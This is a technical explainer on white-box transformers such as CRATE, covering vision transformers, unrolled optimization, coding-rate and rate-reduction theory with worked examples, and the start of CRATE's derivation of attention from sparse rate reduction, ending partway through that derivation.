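# White-box transformers derived from compression and rate-reduction objectives

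## Vision transformers and networks built from optimization steps

White-box transformers are neural networks, mostly for images, whose layers are derived from an explicit objective. Engineers usually design a network's layers by trial and error, but the designers of a white-box transformer start with a formula that scores how compactly a set of vectors represents the data. They then choose an algorithm that improves the score step by step, and make each layer carry out one step. The best-known example is CRATE, from Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, describes such networks as "mathematically fully interpretable" and reports performance "very close" to that of the vision transformer, the standard design for the same tasks.

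If every layer of a network is derived from a stated objective, we can ask how accurate the network is and, separately, whether the derivation lets us understand it. Answering either question requires some familiarity with the vision transformer, whose design CRATE imitates, and with unrolled optimization, the older technique used to derive CRATE.

### The vision transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a network for translating text. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible, creating the vision transformer, or ViT.

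A ViT begins by cutting the image into square patches. If each patch is 16 pixels wide, a 224 × 224 image yields 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in all. Each patch holds 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, or 768 numbers, which a learned matrix maps to a vector of fixed length $D$, called the patch's token. The network adds a learned position vector to each token because the later operations would otherwise ignore where the patch was in the image. It also puts an extra vector, the class token, in front of the others. This token doesn't correspond to any patch, and by the end of the network it represents the whole image.

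The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The first block, attention, mixes information between tokens. Write the $N$ tokens as the rows of a matrix $Z$. An attention head has three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, which turn every token into a query, a key and a value of length $D_h$:

$$Q = ZW_Q, \qquad K = ZW_K, \qquad V = ZW_V,$$

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Z) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)V.$$

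The entry of $QK^\top$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key, and it scores how much token $j$ matters to token $i$. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Token $i$ then receives the average of all the values under those weights. As for the square root, Vaswani and colleagues point out that the dot product of two random vectors grows with their length. They suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish, which would slow training. A layer runs several heads in parallel, joins their outputs and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix. (The CRATE papers write tokens as columns, which transposes these formulas and changes nothing else.)

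Because $W_Q$ and $W_K$ differ, the attention score from token $i$ to token $j$ can be high while the score from $j$ to $i$ is low. If the two matrices were equal, the scores would be symmetric. $W_V$ determines what content moves between tokens, and the scores determine how much. CRATE lacks this flexibility because it uses a single matrix per head in place of all three.

The second block, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, changes each token on its own. It multiplies the token by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix. All tokens in a layer share the same two matrices. With LN for layer normalization, which rescales each token to a standard range, and MSA for multi-head attention, the whole layer is

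$$Z' = Z + \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(Z)), \qquad Z_{\text{next}} = Z' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(Z')).$$

The terms $Z$ and $Z'$ outside the blocks are the skip connections. Each block computes a correction, which the network adds to the block's input. After the last layer, a linear classifier uses the class token to compute a score for each class.

ViT-Base, the smallest of the three designs that Dosovitskiy and colleagues list, has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer, tokens of length 768 and an MLP with an inner width of 3,072, for 86 million parameters in total. These dimensions imply that each layer has about 2.4 million parameters in attention and 4.7 million in the MLP, so roughly two thirds of the network's parameters are in the MLP, which processes each token separately. CRATE replaces the MLP as well as the attention block.

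These equations do not specify what the tokens should look like after, say, the fifth layer, and they give no reason for a layer to contain these two blocks in this order. Dosovitskiy and colleagues examined a trained model and found that some heads in the lowest layers already attend to most of the image, while others attend to areas close to their own patch. But this finding describes one set of trained weights and did not follow from the design. Yu and colleagues raise this objection when they write that the transformer "is empirically designed and lacks a rigorous mathematical interpretation".

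### ImageNet and the measurement of accuracy

Researchers usually test image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with human-checked labels. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) counted 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories in the full collection, called ImageNet-21K. ImageNet-1K is the subset that the organizers of an annual competition chose as a benchmark. It has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million images, each with a single correct label.

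Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the model's first guess is the right class. *Ristretto* (2016), a thesis on simplifying image networks to suit hardware, reports that most researchers at the time preferred top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses, because some classes are hard even for people to tell apart.

Top-1 accuracy also depends on the data a model was trained on. Pre-training means training a network on a large dataset before fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning continues the training on the smaller dataset of interest, usually with a new classifier that has the right number of classes. The choice of pre-training data has a large effect on a ViT. In the experiments of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, ViT-Large reached 85.30% on ImageNet-1K after pre-training on ImageNet-21K, and 87.76% after pre-training on a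 private Google collection of 303 million images. When pre-trained on ImageNet-1K alone, it did worse than the much smaller ViT-Base. They also fine-tuned ViT-Large on images 512 pixels wide, because higher resolution often helps. A gap in accuracy between CRATE and a ViT is therefore evidence about the two designs only if both models had the same pre-training data and image resolution, and preferably a similar number of parameters.

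### Unrolled optimization

An iterative algorithm repeats the same update until its answer stops changing. In unrolled optimization, the designer fixes the number of updates and makes each one a layer of a neural network. *Algorithm Unrolling* (Monga, Li and Eldar, 2019), a review of the technique, traces it to *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (Gregor and LeCun, 2010). The 2010 paper is still the clearest example to learn from, and one of CRATE's two blocks is based on the algorithm that paper unrolls.

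The problem that Gregor and LeCun wanted to solve quickly is sparse coding. Take an input vector $X$, such as the pixels of a small image patch, and a dictionary $W_d$, a matrix whose columns are building blocks. For natural images these building blocks tend to look like short edges at various positions and angles. The task is to find a code $Z$ that rebuilds $X$ from only a few columns:

$$\min_Z \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|X - W_dZ\|_2^2 + \alpha\|Z\|_1 .$$

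The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $Z$, which drives many of them to exactly zero. The number $\alpha$ sets how much reconstruction error to accept in exchange for a sparser code.

A standard method for this problem is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, ISTA. Each step makes two moves. It first goes a short way downhill on the reconstruction error, whose gradient is $W_d^\top(W_dZ - X)$, and then it shrinks every entry towards zero:

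$$Z_{k+1} = h_{\alpha/L}\!\left(Z_k - \tfrac{1}{L}W_d^\top(W_dZ_k - X)\right), \qquad h_\theta(v) = \mathrm{sign}(v)\max(|v| - \theta,\, 0).$$

Here $L$ is a constant larger than the largest eigenvalue of $W_d^\top W_d$, which keeps the downhill move from overshooting. The function $h_\theta$ acts on each entry separately and produces the zeros. With a threshold of 1, for example, an entry of 3 becomes 2 and an entry of −0.4 becomes 0.

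Multiplying out the bracket gives the same step in another form:

$$Z_{k+1} = h_\theta(W_eX + SZ_k), \qquad W_e = \tfrac{1}{L}W_d^\top, \quad S = I - \tfrac{1}{L}W_d^\top W_d, \quad \theta = \tfrac{\alpha}{L}.$$

The expression inside the bracket is now a linear map followed by a threshold, just as an ordinary neural network layer multiplies by a matrix and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry. The matrices are also interpretable. $W_e$ compares the input with each column of the dictionary. When two similar columns could represent the same edge, $S$ makes a large entry for one reduce the entry for the other.

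Gregor and LeCun kept this form, fixed the number of steps in advance, and learned $W_e$, $S$ and $\theta$ from data. They called the result LISTA, for "learned ISTA". They computed the optimal code for each training patch with a slow conventional method, then used backpropagation to train the network to produce an output close to that code. On patches of 10 by 10 pixels with a dictionary of 100 columns, LISTA's squared error was 1.50 after one step, 0.98 after three and 0.52 after seven. FISTA, an accelerated version of ISTA, had an error of 21 after one step. It needed 18 steps to match a single step of LISTA, and 35 with a dictionary of 400 columns.

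Gregor and LeCun explain that LISTA is faster because it only has to work for inputs like those in its training data, whereas ISTA works for any input. In ISTA, the dictionary determines both $W_e$ and $S$, but LISTA learns them as free parameters, and nothing in the training holds them to the formulas above. Unrolling fixes which operations a layer contains and their order, but training sets the parameter values, so a trained layer may no longer be a step of ISTA for any dictionary. Gregor and LeCun also say that there is no guarantee of reaching the true optimum if one runs the trained network for more steps than it was trained for.

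Their experiments with a second algorithm, coordinate descent, which updates one entry of the code at a time, show that the initial values of the trained matrices matter too. With many steps, the trained version did worse than the plain algorithm when its matrices started at random values, but it improved considerably when they started at the values the algorithm prescribes.

Monga and colleagues take a more generous view, that a trained unrolled network can be read as "a parameter optimized algorithm". This seems fair for LISTA, which is trained to match the solution of the sparse coding problem itself, so its remaining error directly measures how well it solves that problem. The reading is less secure when the training target is something else, such as the correct label of a photograph. Another of Gregor and LeCun's experiments suggests that accuracy on labels is a poor guide to how well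 a network optimizes its objective. They fed sparse codes of handwritten digits to a simple classifier, which got 1.33% of the digits wrong with exact codes and only 2.3% wrong with codes from a single step of plain coordinate descent, whose squared error was still 80.5. A classifier can evidently do quite well on codes that are far from optimal, so an unrolled network's accuracy and its faithfulness to the objective need separate tests.

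### From sparse coding to white-box transformers

Skip connections make the transformer a natural candidate for unrolling, because a layer that adds a correction to its input looks much like a step of gradient ascent, which adds a small multiple of the gradient to the current point. But the transformer doesn't come with an objective whose gradient would be that correction. In a longer version of the CRATE paper, subtitled *Compression Is All There Is?*, Yu and colleagues call a network white-box when "the motivation and structure of each network layer is well understood", by which they mean that each layer approximates a small improvement of some desired objective. This definition covers the design of the layers but not their trained weights, so it is narrower than several other things people mean by interpretability.

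In 2020, Yi Ma's group at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed rate reduction, an objective that compares the number of bits needed to store a whole set of vectors with the number needed to store it group by group. Each layer of ReduNet (2021) is a gradient step on this objective, with weights computed directly from the data, without backpropagation. The group reported that ReduNet did not perform competitively on large real-world datasets. CRATE (2023) added a penalty for nonzero entries, which made its layers similar to those of a transformer, and learned its weights by backpropagation. CRATE-α (2024) modified the sparse coding part of each layer so that increasing the network's size would improve performance more.

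Yu and colleagues distinguish forward "optimization" from backward "learning" in CRATE. The forward pass is meant to improve the representation of one image layer by layer, using a model of the data learned from many images during training. Gregor and LeCun used the same arrangement, but CRATE has a different objective and, in image classification, learns from class labels instead of precomputed optimal representations. Members of the group have since made a broader claim in the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026). They argue that existing architectures, including the ordinary transformer, can be interpreted as unrolled optimization algorithms that compress data. This is harder to establish than a claim about CRATE, because the engineers who built those networks did not derive them from any such objective.

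## Coding rate and rate reduction as measures of compression

ReduNet and CRATE both start from the coding rate, a formula that estimates how many bits it takes to store a set of vectors to within a small error. Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020) used it in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations* to build an objective for classification. The vectors are the features a network computes from its inputs, one per image. The objective is high when the features as a whole are spread out and the features of each class are compact.

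### The coding rate

Collect $N$ vectors of length $d$ as the columns of a matrix $Z$. Their coding rate is

$$R(Z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\!\left(I + \frac{d}{N\epsilon^2}ZZ^\top\right).$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error: on average, a decoded vector should lie within distance $\epsilon$ of the original. $I$ is the identity matrix. The matrix $ZZ^\top/N$ describes how far the vectors extend in each direction, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ are the mean squared extents along $d$ perpendicular directions. Since a determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, the coding rate is a sum with one term per direction:

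$$R(Z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\!\left(1 + \frac{d\lambda_i}{\epsilon^2}\right).$$

With natural logarithms, $R$ is in nats per vector, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The total code length for all $N$ vectors is $(N+d)/2$ times the log-determinant, so $R$ is close to the average code length per vector only when $N$ is much larger than $d$.

*ReduNet* (Chan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the formula by packing balls of radius $\epsilon$ into the region that the data occupy. To store a vector, we record the index of a ball that contains it. The decoder returns the centre of that ball, so the error is at most $\epsilon$. The code length is the logarithm of the number of balls.

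To count the balls, assume the vectors follow a Gaussian distribution with variance $\lambda_i$ along direction $i$. In high dimensions, nearly all such vectors lie close to the surface of an ellipsoid with semi-axes $\sqrt{d\lambda_i}$. Blurring the vectors by an error of size $\epsilon$ lengthens the semi-axes to $\sqrt{d\lambda_i + \epsilon^2}$. The volume of an ellipsoid is proportional to the product of its semi-axes, and a ball is an ellipsoid whose semi-axes all equal $\epsilon$, so

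$$\text{number of balls} \approx \prod_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\sqrt{d\lambda_i + \epsilon^2}}{\epsilon} = \prod_{i=1}^{d}\sqrt{1 + \frac{d\lambda_i}{\epsilon^2}},$$

and the logarithm of this product is $R(Z)$. The argument is informal, because it ignores the gaps between balls.

Differential entropy is the more familiar measure of spread for a continuous distribution. For a Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ it equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(2\pi e\Sigma)$. If the data lie on a subspace, at least one eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is zero, so the determinant is zero and the entropy is minus infinity. Entropy therefore can't distinguish data on a line from data on a plane in three-dimensional space. In the coding rate, a direction with $\lambda_i = 0$ contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}\log 1 = 0$, because the blurred ellipsoid is exactly one ball thick in that direction. This difference matters because the objective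 is meant to produce features on low-dimensional subspaces.

The coding rate depends only on the eigenvalues, so rotating all the vectors together doesn't change it. Maximizing any combination of coding rates can therefore determine how groups of features lie relative to one another, but not what a single entry of a feature vector means. The sparsity penalty that CRATE adds does depend on the choice of axes.

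### Coding class by class

Now suppose that each vector belongs to one of $K$ classes, and that class $k$ has $N_k$ vectors, the columns of $Z_k$. Coding each class separately costs, on average,

$$R^c(Z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{N_k}{2N}\log\det\!\left(I + \frac{d}{N_k\epsilon^2}Z_kZ_k^\top\right)$$

nats per vector. This compression term is the average of the classes' own coding rates, weighted by class size. Yu and colleagues define it more generally, with weights that let a vector belong partly to several classes, so that an algorithm can also learn the grouping when there are no labels. CRATE uses a version with learned subspaces in place of classes.

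The rate reduction is the difference

$$\Delta R(Z) = R(Z) - R^c(Z),$$

and the 2020 paper calls the goal of making it as large as possible the principle of maximal coding rate reduction, or MCR². The goal makes sense only if something limits the length of the vectors, because longer vectors always score higher. Yu and colleagues therefore either scale each feature to length 1 or require the squared lengths in class $k$ to add up to $N_k$. They see this as a reason for the normalization steps that engineers already use in neural networks.

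Chan and colleagues prove a lower and an upper bound on the rate reduction. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $Z_kZ_k^\top/N_k$ is the same matrix for every class. If we fix the shape of each class and only rotate the classes relative to one another, the rate reduction is largest when the classes are mutually orthogonal, provided the space has enough dimensions.

### Four vectors in the plane

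Four unit vectors in the plane, two in each of two classes, give $d = 2$ and $N = 4$. With $\epsilon^2 = 0.1$, the factor in $R$ is $2/(4 \times 0.1) = 5$. Each class has two vectors, so the factor in $R^c$ is $2/(2 \times 0.1) = 10$.

Put the first class on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. Then $ZZ^\top$ is diagonal with entries 2 and 2, and

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(11 \times 11) = \ln 11 \approx 2.40.$$

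For the first class, $Z_1Z_1^\top$ has diagonal entries 2 and 0, so the determinant is $21 \times 1$. The second class gives the same value. Each class has weight $N_k/(2N) = 1/4$, and

$$R^c = \tfrac{1}{4}\ln 21 + \tfrac{1}{4}\ln 21 \approx 1.52, \qquad \Delta R \approx 2.40 - 1.52 = 0.88.$$

By the packing argument, the whole set needs about 11 discs and each class about 4.6. If all four vectors lie on the horizontal axis instead, $ZZ^\top$ has diagonal entries 4 and 0, so $R = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 21 \approx 1.52$. The compression term is still 1.52, so the reduction is 0. The table includes two other arrangements.

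| Arrangement | $R$ | $R^c$ | $\Delta R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes on perpendicular axes | 2.40 | 1.52 | 0.88 |
| Classes on lines 45° apart | 2.13 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| All four vectors on one axis | 1.52 | 1.52 | 0 |
| Each class has one vector on each axis | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0 |

The first arrangement has the highest rate reduction possible for four unit vectors in the plane, because it both maximizes $R$ and minimizes $R^c$.

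The third row also applies when both vectors of the first class are $(1, 0)$ and both vectors of the second are $(-1, 0)$. A vertical line separates these classes perfectly, but the rate reduction is 0 because $ZZ^\top$ does not change when a vector is replaced by its negative. Rate reduction measures whether classes occupy different subspaces, which is a stricter requirement than being separable.

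Rate reduction also differs from the amount of information that the features carry about the labels, although Yu and colleagues describe it as a generalization of information gain, and Buchanan and colleagues call it information gain in their textbook. With two equally common classes, a label holds at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats of information, less than the 0.88 in the first row. Rate reduction exceeds this limit because $R$ treats the two lines as a single cloud that fills the plane. Storing the class label and then coding within the class would take at most $0.69 + 1.52 = 2.21$ nats, less than $R = 2.40$.

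### Optimal representations

The main theorem about MCR² describes the features that maximize rate reduction for given labels. Chan and colleagues prove it under four conditions:

- The squared lengths of the vectors in class $k$ add up to $N_k$.
- Class $k$ may span at most $d_k$ dimensions, where $d_k$ is a limit chosen in advance.
- The feature space has room for all the classes: $d \ge d_1 + \dots + d_K$.
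- The acceptable error is small enough: $\epsilon^4 < \dfrac{N_k}{N}\cdot\dfrac{d^2}{d_k^2}$ for every class.

Under these conditions, the subspaces of different classes are orthogonal at any optimum, and each class spans all of its $d_k$ dimensions. The features of a class also spread evenly over its subspace. In precise terms, either all $d_k$ nonzero singular values of $Z_k$ equal $\sqrt{N_k/d_k}$, or all but one are equal and the last is smaller. (The theorem as printed omits the square root, but the proof has it.)

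The proof first shows that the classes are orthogonal at the optimum. If two classes were not orthogonal, we could rotate the classes into mutually orthogonal subspaces. This would leave $R^c$ unchanged and increase $R$, so the original features were not optimal. Once the classes are orthogonal, the objective splits into a separate problem for each class, which is to divide a fixed total of squared length among $d_k$ directions. Each direction's contribution grows at an increasing rate while its share is small and at a decreasing rate once its share is large. The condition on $\epsilon$ ensures that an equal share is large enough to be in the range of decreasing growth, where spreading the length out is better than concentrating it.

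That condition is easy to satisfy. For $K$ classes of equal size that divide the whole space equally, it becomes $\epsilon^4 < K$, which holds for any error smaller than the length of the vectors. The limits $d_k$ are harder to justify, because setting them requires knowing how many dimensions each class needs. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this number is hard to estimate and suggest choosing it by experiment.

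The feature space can also have too few dimensions to meet the theorem's requirement. For example, 768 dimensions, the token length of ViT-Base, are too few for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K to have even one of its own. Chan and colleagues say that the optimal subspaces may not be orthogonal in such cases, though in their experiments the subspaces tended to be as far apart as possible.

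### The contrast with neural collapse

Most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy, a loss that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Chan and colleagues cite work, beginning with Papyan and colleagues in 2020, which found that long training with this loss leads to neural collapse. In neural collapse, the features of each class shrink to a single point, and the points of different classes move as far apart as possible.

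Collapsing each class to a single vector lowers $R^c$, as desired, but it also lowers $R$, which should be large, because the whole set then spans very few dimensions. Two dimensions are too few to show this, so take four unit vectors in four dimensions, again with two classes and $\epsilon^2 = 0.1$. If all four vectors are perpendicular, $R$ is 4.80 and $R^c$ is 3.04, for a reduction of 1.75. If each class collapses to one vector and the two vectors are perpendicular, $R^c$ drops to 1.86, but $R$ drops to 3.04, so the reduction is only 1.19.

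This preference for more dimensions comes from the log-determinant, not from orthogonality between classes alone. Chan and colleagues compare rate reduction with an earlier loss built from nuclear norms (sums of singular values), which reaches its maximum whenever the classes are orthogonal, however few dimensions they span. When Yu and colleagues trained a network to maximize rate reduction on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the features of each class's 5,000 training images spanned more than ten dimensions.

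The argument for keeping these dimensions is that they preserve differences within a class that the label doesn't capture. This could help when someone reuses the features for another task or when some training labels are wrong. Yu and colleagues report that their features were much more robust to wrong labels than features trained with cross-entropy. But collapse doesn't make it harder to predict correct labels, since a linear classifier can easily separate a few distant points. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect higher top-1 accuracy from rate reduction.

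### The landscape of the objective

A network that climbs an objective in small steps might stop at a poor local maximum, where every small change makes things worse but a better solution exists elsewhere. The theorem of 2021 covers only the global optimum. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Global Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction*, studied the other points where the gradient is zero. They replaced the constraint on length with a penalty,

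$$\max_Z \; R(Z) - R^c(Z) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|Z\|_F^2,$$

where $\|Z\|_F^2$ is the sum of all squared entries, and they dropped the limits $d_k$. The penalty weight $\lambda$ (not one of the eigenvalues above) must be positive and satisfy

$$\lambda \le \frac{d}{N\epsilon^2}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{N/N_{\max}} - 1}{\sqrt{N/N_{\max}} + 1},$$

where $N_{\max}$ is the size of the largest class. Every local maximum then has orthogonal classes, and each class spreads evenly over its subspace. Every other point with zero gradient is a strict saddle, meaning that the objective curves upwards in at least one direction. Gradient ascent from a random start almost surely avoids such points, so it ends at a local maximum.

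This is a strong result for such a complicated function, but some of the local maxima are useless. The theorem allows a class to span zero dimensions, which means all its features are the zero vector. Even setting every feature to zero is a local maximum, because near zero $R$ and $R^c$ cancel to leading order and only the penalty remains. With 1,000 classes and 768 dimensions, at least 232 classes would have all their features equal to zero at any local maximum.

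The global maximum of rate reduction can be worse than a local one if the classes differ in size. At the global maximum, the smallest classes get as many dimensions as they can use, and the largest may get none. Wang and colleagues ran gradient ascent with 100 dimensions and classes of 30, 70, 40 and 60 vectors. By their theorem, these classes would get 30, 0, 40 and 30 dimensions at the global maximum. Gradient ascent instead found a local maximum with 24, 23, 27 and 26 dimensions, a kind of solution they consider more useful.

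The penalized problem isn't always equivalent to the original one. Wang and colleagues prove a correspondence between the global solutions of the two problems when classes are equal in size, but only for extremely small $\epsilon$. With 1,000 vectors in four classes, their bound requires $\epsilon$ to be below $10^{-100}$, whereas their experiments use 0.5. The bound is sufficient rather than necessary, so the correspondence may also hold for larger $\epsilon$.

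Both theorems also treat the features as free variables, as if a network could place each image's vector anywhere. The optimum then depends on the number of vectors in each class, not on the images themselves, so shuffling the labels would not change it. Wang and colleagues tested whether real networks can reach this optimum by training small ones on subsets of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in four classes, the trained network reached an objective value of 215.61, equal to the theoretical maximum to two decimals. This shows that a flexible network can optimize the objective on its training images, but not how it would perform on new ones.

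Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Local Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction via Error Bounds*, prove that once gradient ascent comes close to a local maximum, each step reduces the remaining gap by at least a constant factor. They note that this doesn't automatically carry over to training a network's parameters. Their sufficient condition for that case requires at least $dN$ parameters, one for every entry of $Z$. They leave the sparse version of the objective, on which CRATE is based, to future work.

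### Limits of the measure

The coding rate uses the data only through $ZZ^\top$, so two sets with the same $ZZ^\top$ get the same rate whatever their shape. This is appropriate for Gaussian data, which need the longest code for a given covariance. Other data may need a much shorter one. If the decoder had a list of the four vectors in the plane, one could store them exactly by number at $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats each, compared with a coding rate of 2.40. The Gaussian assumption applies to the features, not the images, and a network can in principle turn a curved class into a flat one. But Chan and colleagues expect the simplest version of ReduNet to work only when each class is already close to a subspace or a Gaussian, and they note that real image classes are more complicated.

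The error $\epsilon$ is a free parameter that strongly affects the coding rate and rate reduction. For the perpendicular classes in the plane, the rate reduction is 0.14 with $\epsilon^2 = 1$, 0.88 with $\epsilon^2 = 0.1$ and 1.96 with $\epsilon^2 = 0.01$. Values are comparable only if $\epsilon$, the dimension and the scale of the vectors are the same, and the theorems don't determine the best $\epsilon$ for a given dataset.

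Even for Gaussian data, the log-determinant is only an approximation. The exact minimum cost for a mean squared error of $D = \epsilon^2$, called the rate-distortion function, is

$$R_{\text{exact}}(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\lambda_i}{\min(L, \lambda_i)}, \qquad \text{with } L \text{ chosen so that } \sum_{i=1}^{d}\min(L, \lambda_i) = D.$$

An optimal code uses no bits on directions whose variance is below $L$. When $D$ equals the total variance, the exact rate is zero because the decoder can return the mean every time, but the log-determinant formula still gives a positive number. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) show in *A Simple but Accurate Approximation for Multivariate Gaussian Rate-Distortion Function* that the formula exceeds the exact rate by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2$, or 0.35 nats, per dimension. If the data vary in every direction, the gap disappears as $\epsilon$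 shrinks.

The gap between the formula and the exact rate remains for data on a subspace, the case the coding rate was meant to handle. Each class in the plane example lies on a line with variance 1, so its exact rate is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1/0.1) \approx 1.15$ nats, while the formula gives 1.52. The formula divides the permitted error equally between the two directions, although an optimal code would use all of it on the line. For data that fill $r$ of $d$ dimensions, the gap approaches $\tfrac{r}{2}\ln(d/r)$ as $\epsilon$ goes to zero, or 12.7 nats for a class that fills 10 of 128 dimensions. Because the gap depends on $r$, it can affect which of two representations scores higher. In the plane example, using exact rates would raise the rate reduction for the perpendicular classes from 0.88 to 1.15 nats.

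Huang and colleagues propose multiplying the identity matrix in the formula by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, chosen so that the approximate rate reaches zero at the same error as the exact rate. For a class on a line in the plane, $\alpha$ is $\sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.41$, and the estimate becomes 1.07 nats, much closer to the exact 1.15. Their guarantee is weak in this case because the lower bound on the estimate's error goes to minus infinity when any direction has zero variance. They also built the correction into AR-ReduNet, a variant of ReduNet, and report that it classified MNIST digits more accurately than the original.

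## CRATE: how a transformer layer is derived from sparse rate reduction

CRATE is based on sparse rate reduction (SRR), which is rate reduction minus a penalty on nonzero entries. CRATE applies SRR to the tokens of one image, whereas the original rate reduction compares the features of many images. Individual patches have no class labels, so CRATE uses learned subspaces in place of classes. Deriving the layer used in the experiments from this objective takes ten approximations, numbered 1 to 10 here.

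### The objective and its target

Write the $N$ tokens of an image as the columns of a $d \times N$ matrix $Z$. Yu and colleagues look for a network that turns images into token sets with a high average value of

$$R(Z) - R^c(Z \mid U) - \lambda\|Z\|_0 .$$

The last term imposes a penalty of $\lambda$ for each nonzero entry of $Z$. Unlike rate reduction, this penalty depends on the choice of axes, and it is lower for rotations that give the tokens more zeros.

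The target distribution for tokens is a mixture of $K$ zero-mean Gaussians, each confined to a $p$-dimensional subspace. A token from the $k$-th Gaussian has the form $z = U_k\alpha$, where $U_k$ is a $d \times p$ matrix with orthonormal columns and $\alpha$ is a vector of $p$ random coefficients. The model describes the distribution of each token but not how tokens depend on each other, for example which parts of an object tend to occur together.

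Let $A_k = U_k^\top Z$ be the coordinates of all tokens in the $k$-th subspace. The compression term adds up the coding rates of these projections:

$$R^c(Z \mid U) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\det\!\left(I + \beta A_k^\top A_k\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{p}{N\epsilon^2}.$$

Here every token contributes to all $K$ terms through its projection onto each subspace, whereas in the class-based version each vector contributes only to its own class's term.

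This difference matters when the subspaces are perpendicular and together fill the whole space. Suppose the subspaces are the two axes of the plane, with four tokens on them at $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. Rotating the tokens by 45° while leaving the axes in place moves each token as far from its nearest axis as a unit vector can be, but $R$ and $R^c$ stay the same because $ZZ^\top$ does not change. Only the sparsity penalty changes, since the number of nonzero entries rises from four to eight. A low $R^c$ therefore doesn't guarantee that each token is close to one of the subspaces.

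Each layer also has its own subspaces, so the objective changes from layer to layer. Backpropagation fits the subspaces to the training task, and the training loss does not include SRR. In the longer version of the paper, Yu and colleagues argue that training on many kinds of task will nevertheless fit the subspaces to the tokens. The derivation depends on this empirical claim.

### Denoising a single token

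Before turning to whole sets of tokens, Yu and colleagues motivate attention with a simpler problem. A clean token $z$ comes from the Gaussian mixture, and we observe $x = z + \sigma w$, where $w$ is standard Gaussian noise. The estimate of $z$ with the smallest mean squared error is the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[z \mid x]$. Tweedie's formula, a classical result in statistics, expresses this mean through the probability density $q$ of the noisy tokens:

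$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid x] = x + \sigma^2\nabla\log q(x).$$

The correction moves $x$ towards places where noisy tokens are more common. For a Gaussian mixture we can calculate it. Let $\Sigma_k$ be the covariance of the $k$-th Gaussian and $r_k(x)$ the probability that $x$ came from it. Differentiating $\log q$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid x] = \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x)\left[I - \sigma^2(\Sigma_k + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\right]x .$$

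Along a direction inside the subspace with variance $v$, the bracket multiplies $x$ by $v/(v + \sigma^2)$, which is close to 1 when the noise is small. Along any direction perpendicular to the subspace it multiplies by 0. The bracket is thus approximately $U_kU_k^\top$, the projection onto the subspace. Using the same approximation in $r_k$, and assuming that the constants in front of the exponentials are equal for all $K$ Gaussians, we get

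$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid x] \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,U_kU_k^\top x, \qquad w = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\|U_1^\top x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}, \dots, \frac{\|U_K^\top x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The best estimate is a weighted sum of projections, with most of the weight on the subspace where the projection is longest. For example, suppose the subspaces are the two axes of the plane, with $x = (1, 0.1)$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$. The softmax of 5 and 0.05 gives weights of 0.993 and 0.007, so the estimate is $(0.993, 0.0007)$, with the second component reduced almost to zero.

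This formula looks like attention with $K$ heads, in which a single matrix $U_k$ serves as the query, key and value matrices. But its softmax runs over subspaces, whereas attention's runs over tokens within each head. Yu and colleagues write that their attention block reduces to this denoiser when there is one token and the constants are suitable, with "one minor difference" in how it combines the heads. The difference is not minor, because with a single token the softmax in each head has just one entry, which must be 1, so the block returns the plain sum of the projections. If the subspaces are perpendicular and together span the whole space, that sum is the original token with all its noise.

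### From the compression term to attention

With many tokens, the derivation starts from $R^c$ instead. Approximation 1 splits the objective in two. Each layer first takes a step meant to reduce $R^c$, then a separate step meant to reduce $\lambda\|Z\|_0 - R$. A step on $R^c$ alone can also reduce $R$, which works against the full objective.

The gradient of the compression term is

$$\nabla R^c = \beta\sum_{k=1}^{K}U_kA_k\left(I + \beta A_k^\top A_k\right)^{-1}.$$

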